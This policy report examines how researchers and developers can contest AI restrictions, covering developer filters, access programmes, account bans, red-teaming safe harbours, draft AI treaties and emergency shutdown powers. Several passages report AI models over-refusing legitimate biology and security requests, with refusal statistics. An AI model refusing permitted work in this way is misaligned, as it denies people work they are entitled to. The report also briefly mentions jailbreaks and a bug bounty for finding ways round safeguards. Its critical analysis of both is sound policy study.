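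Congress could give the administration a stronger legal basis. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. The proposal would spare them conflicting state rules, but an overly strict federal rule would apply in every state.

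In November 2026, the Justice Department created another group with a different task, which is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The case for the state laws

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that without action by Congress, the president has no independent power to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*). He promised to fight any attempt to withdraw federal money from Colorado. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to block federal spending on the executive order.

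They can also argue that the frontier laws hardly obstruct anyone. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to publish a safety plan, and California's main duties do not apply to small start-ups. The administration's complaint about the cost of complying with many laws is more convincing for rules like Colorado's, which also affected ordinary businesses that used AI. Even light duties can become expensive if dozens of states set different deadlines or definitions of an incident.

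A right to compute has risks. Suppose Montana learned that a company planned to train a model that might help people make biological weapons. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that stopping the training run was necessary. The company could reply that nobody knows what the model will be able to do, or that the state could wait and restrict the model's release. A judge might accept that argument and let a dangerous project continue. The same test would protect a harmless project from officials with only a vague fear, and the harmless and dangerous projects may look much alike before training starts.

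## Can researchers appeal when a developer's safeguards block them?

A researcher blocked by a developer's safeguards can usually ask the company to reconsider, but the published terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes do not mention a reviewer outside the company. Montana's Right to Compute Act restrains governments, and the EU AI Act gives most of its appeal rights to the companies that supply models. Neither law entitles a scientist to use a particular company's model, so safeguards such as filters and access tiers can stop legitimate research without any official being involved.

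### From a weaker answer to a lost account

The mildest form of blocking is a switch to a weaker model. When Claude Fable 5's biology filter flags a question, the question goes to Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* reported that even a question about mitochondria, a standard school biology topic, set off the filter.

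Anthropic expected these false positives and accepted them because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. It said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux warned that if every new model had the same filters, people would be unable to ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

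In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and reported that the new version diverted about 85 percent fewer requests to the weaker model, Opus 5. Patients can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results. But questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

A company can also refuse a question, suspend the user's account, or offer a model only to people it has approved. Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only through Anthropic's trusted-access programmes, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

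### How often the filters are wrong

The 85 percent figure is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not publish the original rate. It said the change would help healthcare professionals and people with everyday health and educational questions, but it did not break the figure down by type of user. Suppose the old filter diverted 10,000 requests a day, 9,000 from patients and students and 1,000 from professional biologists. The new filter could cut the total by 85 percent by letting through 8,500 of the requests from patients and students, while still diverting all 1,000 from the biologists.

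Anthropic also decides what counts as a mistake. It defines a false positive as a filter firing on content outside the scope it has chosen to block. Virology is inside that scope, so when the filter diverts a vaccine researcher's question, Anthropic considers the filter to be working properly, even if the research is harmless.

Two papers from Anthropic do give absolute rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 real conversations with Claude to test filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model refused 0.38 percentage points more of them than the unfiltered one, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later design refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

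Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with biology, so a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.05 percent of harmless requests could still block a very high share of those from biologists. Suppose users send a million harmless requests, 2,000 of them from professional biologists, and the filter wrongly blocks 500. If all 500 came from the biologists, the filter would have blocked a quarter of their requests.

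| Users | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional biologists | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 998,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

In this example, a biologist who sent 20 questions a day would have about four blocked, while most other users would never notice the filter.

Tests on sensitive subjects do find much higher rates. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs 500 dangerous prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud with harmless versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.8 out of 100 for refusing the harmless versions, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini also helped far more with the dangerous prompts, with a risk score of 66 compared with Claude's 14. Their developers have since replaced both models.

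*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,390 real examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help securing a system and 34.3 percent of requests for help analysing malware. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. A student competition is not a random sample of security work, but the result suggests that honest researchers cannot avoid refusals just by explaining their work to the model, so the company has to check who is asking.

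### Getting approved for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI both run such checks, and approved users get fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. The Defense Access tier covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a software flaw is real. Individuals on a paid plan can apply with a photo ID and a description of their work.

Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on computer systems, is open only to organisations, so a researcher who develops exploits professionally cannot apply as an individual, however good her record. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs a client reference or a redacted document from recent work. The highest tier, Specialized Access, covers tests of systems such as power grids, and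 Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also has different levels and is not available in every region. Individuals must have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key before OpenAI will check their identity. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may also ask about applicants' defensive work and weighs whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

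| Route | Who can apply | Target time | What the company offers after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Two days | A new application after seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | The same, with any lower tier already granted |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | None | The same, with any lower tier already granted |
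| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Individuals in supported regions | None stated | Another attempt, if the verification page allows it |

These checks can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a case under an earlier version of the programme in which Claude blocked a researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher within three hours. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can also use it while Anthropic considers them for the higher one. This resembles interim relief, which is hard to get against a government control.

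Anthropic's instructions for rejected applicants say they can apply again, preferably with stronger evidence, but do not mention an appeal. For approved users whom the filter still blocks, Anthropic (2026) included a form for reporting suspected false positives in an approval e-mail to one applicant. Its own team reviews these reports. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

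OpenAI gives refused applicants less help. Its support staff cannot override a refusal or provide details of the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user of OpenAI's forum claimed that Anthropic had approved him at once, while OpenAI's system kept rejecting him even though the identity check succeeded. He said support told him it could not escalate the matter. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user said that OpenAI had approved him before, then removed his access when his paid plan lapsed. He said that after he renewed the plan, his new request was neither approved nor clearly denied. Nobody has verified either account, and two complaints do not show how common such problems are.

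OpenAI acknowledges one error, a technical fault in its verification process. After fixing it, the company removed access from the affected accounts, apologised and invited the users to reapply, without promising to restore their access. The fault may have let in people who did not qualify, in which case a fresh check was reasonable, but qualified users also had to reapply.

### Access for biologists

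A biologist without an institution has fewer options, because OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form is for organisations. Applicants must describe their research, declare that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, and report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, and the terms do not provide for an appeal.

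OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two routes to access the company's more specialised biology model, one for organisations with business agreements and one for laboratories at US universities. A foreign university would therefore have to qualify through a business agreement. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life science research special access program* that its ordinary safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers" doing legitimate science.

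In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was setting up a programme for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which includes the Mythos models. The government's involvement could make a refusal harder to contest. If officials advised against an applicant but Anthropic sent the refusal, the applicant might not know there was a government decision to challenge.

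### Suspended accounts and the safe harbour

A suspension stops all of a researcher's work with a model, including the harmless parts. Both companies let users contest a ban through a form. According to its transparency reports, Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent of those appealed. Most of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers, fraudsters or people in unsupported countries, so a low rate is unsurprising. But the figures do not show how many researchers appealed or how often they won, and Anthropic decided the appeals against its own bans.

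People who test safeguards are especially at risk of suspension, because a researcher trying to make a model misbehave looks much like someone who means harm. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages such work. In one of their examples, Midjourney suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

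Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow responsible disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, and could give suspended researchers an explanation and an impartial appeal. Longpre and colleagues objected to policies that let only the company decide whether somebody acted in good faith. About 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

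Companies have adopted more of the legal part than the technical part. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard statement that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research and promise not to sue over it. Such a promise does not reopen a suspended account. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced testers to look for general ways round the company's safeguards, but Anthropic chose the participants.

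American law offers little help. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because it thought the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms.

European researchers have a better argument for a right to appeal. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, generally lets people contest a decision made solely by a computer, and demand human review, if the decision significantly affects them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated. A scientist would have to show that losing access to a model was comparably serious, and a company could avoid the rule by having an employee make the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving users of online platforms access to independent dispute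 bodies, although their decisions are not binding. That right applies to services that spread users' posts to the public, not to private conversations with a chatbot.

### Should a company explain its refusals?

Developers have a serious reason to keep some of their checks secret. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes five cases in which Anthropic banned accounts. In one, a grant application presented the researchers as civilians, although the project was linked to a military research institute. The operator later returned under new identities. If Anthropic told such people exactly what had given them away, they could hide it next time.

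This argument is much stronger for the signs a company uses to detect deception than for its approval criteria. Anthropic already publishes detailed requirements for Red Team Access, which does little to help impostors because certifications and registry entries are hard to fake and Anthropic can check them with the issuers. Telling an honest applicant that the company could not confirm her employer would reveal very little and might let her correct the mistake. OpenAI's refusal to give any details seems broader than necessary.

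The same report shows why researchers object to a company judging its own case. Another of the banned accounts belonged to someone planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic acknowledged that such work can help scientists recognise strains that might cause a pandemic. The ban may have been right, but Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and the techniques involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped a weapons project or a scientist trying to prevent a pandemic.

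Companies have commercial reasons to correct some mistakes voluntarily. Blocked customers can go to a competitor, and Anthropic took about two months to greatly reduce its diversion of biology questions. Competition helps patients and students more than virologists, who are few and whose requests carry more risk. Companies also have good reason to fear wrongly approving a request more than wrongly refusing one, because the government shut down Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak.

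An outside panel could not rehear 52,000 appeals every six months. It could more easily take cases from researchers whom a university had vetted in advance, and read the company's reasons in confidence. The hardest question would be whether to let the panel restore access, since the company would probably be blamed if the panel let a dangerous user back in. If the panel could only require different staff to decide the case again and give reasons, that responsibility would stay with the company, but the company could still refuse access.

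## What appeals do draft AI treaties provide?

A researcher turned away by one AI company can try another, but a developer refused under a worldwide treaty on large training runs would have nowhere else to go, so the ability to appeal would matter more. No such treaty is in force. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft lets a government complain that a decision on a training run is taking too long, but it provides no appeal against a refusal. A later version also removes the option to complain about delay.

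### Two versions of MIRI's draft

The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15 states and a staff led by a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the Executive Council, and a conference in which every member state has one vote would elect the other ten.

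Scher and colleagues published the later version in November 2025. Its Executive Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to its decisions. The council oversees a Coalition Technical Body, which does most of what the agency would have done. Other states can join the treaty, but they have only a review conference every three years instead of a yearly conference. Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects who leads AI development, and that a small council can change the rules faster. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes the same structure.

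| Question | Website draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency extends the period | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Appeal against delay | A government can go to the Director or the Executive Council | None |
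| Appeal against refusal | None | None |
| Exemptions | Two-thirds of the Executive Council | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Urgent changes to thresholds | Lapse after 30 days unless a Council majority approves | Lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve |
| Disputes between states | Executive Council, by majority | Executive Council, by consensus |

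Both versions come with a warning that the drafters are not well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses. Negotiators could add an appeal that the drafts lack, but the existing clauses are specific enough to show what would happen to a developer who disagreed with a decision.

### Getting permission to train

Both versions exempt training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues consider the models trained at that scale so far harmless. This exemption probably prevents more over-restriction than any appeal could, because most students and hobbyists would never need to ask permission.

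Article IV of the website draft requires a government to report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, including runs by private companies. The report must contain all the training code and an estimate of the compute. Agency staff must be able to inspect the training data under supervision, and the agency can refuse the run at its discretion if they do not get enough access. The agency approves some small changes in advance, so the developer does not have to stop and ask about each one.

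If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run can go ahead, whereas a missed deadline at BIS does not give a US exporter a licence. However, the agency can extend its deadline as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A government can appeal "excessive delays" to the Director or the Executive Council.

The agency needs some power to extend the 30-day period. Otherwise, a government could report hundreds of runs in one week and hide a dangerous one among them, knowing that the staff could not read every file in time. But with no limit on extensions, an overworked or hostile official could extend the period indefinitely by sending a standard letter every month.

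In the November paper, a lack of response never counts as approval. US and Chinese inspectors must both agree to a training run, and the developer can use only training methods on a list kept by the technical body, so a developer with a better method would first have to get it added. The paper is not entirely consistent about approval, though. An explanatory note in one version describes "reporting but not approval" for runs of this size, and another version omits that note.

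### A medical model that trains in four weeks

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a model that reads medical scans. The run would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 512 H100s. The treaty rates an H100 at 990 TFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second, and the group expects to use 40 percent of that capacity.

- Speed of the cluster: 512 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.03 × 10^17 operations a second
- Training time: 5 × 10^23 ÷ 2.03 × 10^17 ≈ 2.47 million seconds, or about 28.5 days

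The first review period under the website draft is 30 days, so the hospital could wait longer for permission than it needs to train the model, even if nobody at the agency reviewed the application. Assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour, keeping the chips idle for those 30 days would cost about $740,000, slightly more than the training itself.

A hospital could avoid most of this delay by submitting its code while still collecting scans. A month is also short compared with the years it can take to bring a medical product to patients. The delay would matter more if the hospital had to learn from each run before designing the next. Ten such runs would take 285 days without review and 585 days with a 30-day wait before each.

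The hospital might prefer to save compute by adapting an existing model, but both versions treat any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, which they ban above 10^23 FLOP. The hospital's run is five times that size, so it would have to train from scratch or get an exemption. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have already released the weights of many powerful models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can stop large modifications.

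The hospital would still depend on the agency after approval. Under the website draft, the agency can pause a run if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, so a problem in somebody else's medical model could stop the hospital's work.

Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s must be in a declared data centre, where the agency can use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips to check what the chips are doing. It can also limit the chips' speed or the connections between them. If the agency decides that these methods cannot rule out prohibited work, the operator must switch the chips off. The hospital could therefore lose its computing power because the monitoring technology was inadequate, even if no one suspected it of cheating.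 Under the November paper, the Executive Council could also deactivate chips remotely.

### Exemptions and emergency changes

An exemption could spare the hospital much of this. Under the website draft, the Executive Council can create exemptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations if the Director-General considers them safe. An exemption could allow supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. This would correct a class of false positives without each hospital having to argue its own case.

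The exemption needs ten votes out of fifteen, so six states could block it. The draft gives the hospital no right to apply for it and does not require the Council to explain a refusal. In the November paper, the technical body can authorise specialised runs itself, which may be quicker, but the United States or China can veto its decision.

The Director-General can also tighten the rules immediately if waiting would create a security risk, by changing the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the website draft, the Council votes if it has not reached consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep the change.

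This clause is one of the draft's better protections against over-restriction because the agency has to win support to keep an emergency rule, whereas an is-informed letter stays in force until the Commerce Department withdraws it. But 30 days is longer than the hospital's training run. If the Director-General lowered the ban to 10^23 FLOP the day before the hospital started, the hospital could lose a month even if every Council member later voted against the change. The clause also does not state whether runs already in progress may finish, or whether the Director-General can issue the same change again after it lapses.

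Under the November paper, an emergency rule continues only if both the United States and China approve it. Either country could therefore end an unnecessary restriction, but it could also end a necessary one because it wanted to resume training, which is a serious drawback if the emergency is real.

### Researchers' questions

Article VIII, on restricted research, is the only part of either version that lets individual researchers approach the international body about its limits. They can ask its Research Controls division whether their work counts as restricted and, if so, whether it is banned or only controlled. Controlled work may continue under monitoring. Researchers can also ask the division to change these boundaries. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides what counts as a nuclear secret.

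A prompt answer could save a cautious researcher from abandoning harmless work, but the treaty sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal to anyone outside the division. The officials who classify research would also decide whether they had classified it correctly. Changes to the categories would have to follow the same procedure as changes to the compute thresholds, so the Executive Council would have some control over them.

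The two versions define restricted research differently. The website draft includes any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient. Those methods include how developers select data and divide text into pieces for a model to process, so a student who found a slightly more efficient way to train a language model could fall within the definition. The November paper restricts an improvement to training methods only if it would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required to reach it.

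The November paper also encourages research for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The weather group's research would probably qualify, but its training run would still need approval from US and Chinese inspectors, because encouraged research is not exempt from the compute threshold. A researcher could usefully raise this sort of conflict with the division. The division could clarify the research rules, but Article VIII gives it no power to approve the run.

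A researcher who misunderstands the boundary could be punished, because each state must penalize people who conduct restricted research. Both versions also forbid publishing or teaching banned research, and they allow officials to interview former researchers and monitor their whereabouts. A researcher could presumably contest a penalty in a national court, but the treaty does not require governments to provide such a court.

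### Complaints between governments

Article XI covers disputes between member states. Suppose Brazil thinks India is hiding a training run. India must acknowledge Brazil's concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If Brazil is not satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter or order a short-notice inspection.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make India give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. These measures would all restrict a state further, so none would help a state that wanted a restriction lifted.

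The article's first sentence lets a government raise concerns about how the treaty is carried out, which might include a complaint that the agency is too strict. But only another state is required to reply. The Executive Council oversees its staff and could perhaps correct them, but Article XI does not authorise anyone to order that a run be approved or a pause ended.

MIRI suggests that the Council could act as a "neutral arbitrator", but this is hard to reconcile with the November paper. If Brazil complained that US inspectors had blocked a Brazilian medical model to protect an American company, the Council could find a violation only if the United States agreed. Under the website draft, the Council decides by majority, so one member could not block a finding, but neither version requires a Council member to step aside from its own case.

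Scher and colleagues borrowed parts of Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but left out its reference to the International Court of Justice. They also cut the time limit for answering a request for clarification from ten days to five. They hope that fast rulings will persuade governments to wait before taking what their draft treaty calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities.

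The treaty permits such an attack as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of its rules. A false positive could therefore lead to the destruction of a legitimate data centre. A chance to explain itself within five days might matter more to an accused state than any appeal about permits. But Article II assumes that a developer that exceeds the training limits without explicit authorisation intends to create superintelligence, and it does not explain how the developer could prove otherwise.

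The attacking state must publish a statement of its purpose and targets, and the Executive Council must later review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If it was not, the Council can use its powers under Article XI against the attacker. Neither version provides for compensation to the owner of the data centre. Under the November paper, the United States or China could also block a Council ruling against its own attack.

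### Where the hospital would stand

The hospital has no standing under either version. If its government has joined the treaty, that government could appeal against delay under the website draft, but might not want to use its influence on one medical model. A hospital in a non-member state would have even less chance of help. Other states would normally refuse to sell it AI chips, and its government could not use Article XI on its behalf.

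The website draft lets the government choose between two reviewers, "the Director" and the Executive Council. "The Director" probably means the Director-General, who runs the office responsible for the delay. The Council is further from the daily decisions, and its members could press the staff for an answer. That makes it somewhat more independent than the US Under Secretary who hears appeals against his own bureau. But the Council also appoints the Director-General and approves the agency's rules, and its members are governments with their own interests in AI.

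Neither reviewer has a deadline, and the draft does not specify what they can order if they find a delay excessive. The agency could end the delay by refusing the run, and the government would then have no appeal left. A right to contest delay but not refusal might even encourage hasty refusals.

Under the November paper, the hospital would need approval from the inspectors of two rival powers, China and the United States. Each would have some reason to treat the other's developers fairly, because an unjustified refusal could provoke one in return. Brazil could not retaliate in the same way. If either government's inspectors refused, the only higher authority would be a Council on which that government had a veto.

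The treaty also gives the hospital little protection if the agency makes a mistake. The agency's staff must protect commercial secrets, but the hospital has no claim for damages if they leak its training code. The treaty protects whistleblowers more strongly by treating unauthorised disclosure of their identities as a violation.

National law might fill some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could centralise AI chips using eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The government would then have to pay the owners. This compensation would help a company that lost its hardware, but probably not one that kept its chips and was refused permission to train.

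### Why MIRI accepts false positives

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do. They use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They accept that this will restrict some harmless models, because missing a dangerous one could lead to human extinction.

They also want the limit set low enough to allow for better training methods. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, so a limit that is safe now could soon be too high. They propose restricting research to slow this trend, but do not expect to stop it completely.

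They also argue that strict limits on training permit lighter limits on use. If nobody trains a dangerous model, people can keep using existing ones with less intrusive monitoring. Once such a model exists, inspectors would also have to check what people do with it. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI is hard to distinguish from dangerous AI, which makes such checks unattractive.

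These are good reasons for a low threshold if one shares MIRI's view of the danger, but weaker reasons for denying the hospital an appeal, because its run is already below the ceiling. Suppose the inspectors refused the run because they thought some training code was missing, when they had overlooked a file. Correcting that mistake would not raise the limit for anyone else.

An appeal about how dangerous the model is would be harder to justify. The reviewers would know no more than the inspectors about what a model that had not yet been trained might do, and a determined developer could keep appealing until it found a sympathetic panel. A treaty could therefore allow appeals about facts and procedure but leave judgements about risk to the inspectors. The hospital could then appeal over the overlooked file, but not on the grounds that an inspector was too cautious.

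Scher and colleagues warn that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit. They give this as a reason to review changes to the treaty's rules carefully, but do not call for the same review of individual refusals.

### Six other proposals

Most other proposals for AI treaties and agencies contain less procedural detail than MIRI's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would ban training above an agreed amount of compute. Its Article 10 calls for a review conference at least once a year to ensure that enforcement is adequate and discuss developments in AI. A government could argue there that the cap was too low, but the hospital could have trained its model twelve times between conferences. A simple cap does require fewer individual decisions from officials,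 which gives them fewer chances to make mistakes.

The Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, would set compute thresholds and create a commission to monitor compliance. The commission could also take reports of excessive enforcement, but only if its task were changed.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in 2025, would rely on a network of national AI safety institutes, which would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A developer might be able to challenge its own country's institute in a national court, which is more than MIRI's draft offers, but the developer's chances of success would vary by country.

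Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and other countries would restrict trade in AI products and chips with any country that failed certification. A company that was refused a licence would therefore have a dispute with its own government. If the country lost its certificate, all its developers could suffer, including those that had followed every rule, but only the government could object.

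The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention for AI in 2024. Such a treaty starts with general commitments, and governments add detailed protocols later. The UN climate convention, which works this way, lets states accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes in advance, but very few have done so. An AI convention with the same clause would probably leave most complaints to negotiation.

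*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, goes further by proposing an International AI Tribunal alongside an international regulator.

| Proposal | Main control | Likely place for a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | A ban above a compute limit | Yearly review conference |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (2023) | Compute thresholds | Compliance commission, if governments widened its task |
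| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | Audits and pauses above a compute threshold | National institute, then perhaps a national court |
| Trager and co-authors (2023) | Certification of countries, backed by trade restrictions | National authorities for a company; the certifying organisation for a state |
| CIGI framework convention (2024) | General commitments, with protocols to follow | Negotiation, unless a protocol creates something stronger |
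| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Licensing and compute limits | International AI Tribunal |

Of the six, *A Narrow Path* comes closest to providing an independent court. The hospital would still need its government to bring the case, unless the tribunal let private parties do so. The tribunal would also need to rule quickly, since even three months is longer than three consecutive training runs of 28.5 days each.

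## How could a review body judge urgent restrictions based on secret evidence?

Urgent restrictions are harder to review than the hospital's dispute over an overlooked file, which a reviewer could settle by opening the file. The authority may not want to describe its evidence, such as an intercepted message or a newly found flaw, and the restriction may do most of its damage before anyone else has examined that evidence. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had both problems. The American proposals from that summer focus on deadlines and the burden of proof. Courts and officials have more experience with secret evidence in sanctions and immigration cases.

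### A power to block models

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He would limit this power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Two days later, the government improvised such a power against Anthropic. It did so in a letter sent without published standards, which Rozenshtein presumes Amodei did not intend.

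Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* suggested that the essay might weaken Anthropic's position in court, since the government had acted on one of the four risks after a report from an outside company, Amazon. But Amazon has a financial interest in Anthropic, so it would not qualify as an independent evaluator under the framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay.

The framework offers several ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to sue the developer and let a court impose the remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Congress could also let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. This would avoid much of the problem of secret evidence, because the company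 would usually know what the evaluator had found. But the agency could not then act on an informant's report that a hostile group had got past a model's filters.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) would leave more to the agency and impose strict deadlines on it. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wants Congress to create an independent agency to evaluate models and a separate legal power to act on its findings. He argues that without the power, the government will keep using export controls, and that without the evaluator, it will restrict models based on unchecked claims.

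Under Rasser's plan, the agency would have 72 hours to check a reported threat and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to obtain independent validation and give a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, and the courts could review the result. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify restricting access until the developer fixed the safeguards.

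Others want similar protections. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would subject emergency action to prompt judicial review, and the Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction.

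An earlier plan, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring and emergency powers. Critics objected that it would regulate even weather models. The Center replied in its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempted them. Developers could claim the exemption through a fast-track form, which would help the university's weather group if officials answered it promptly. A developer whose system wasn't exempt would need a way to appeal a refused permit and a much faster way to appeal an emergency order.

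### Three bills in the House

The Center for AI Policy's bill had no sponsor in Congress when it appeared in April 2024, according to a report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center later published a successor, the Responsible AI Act. Neither version seems to have reached a legislature, and Rasser's plan and Anthropic's framework are not bills. But by December 2026, three bills that overlap with these proposals were before the House of Representatives.

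Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, while a final one could last up to 90 and be renewed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the developer could seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington.

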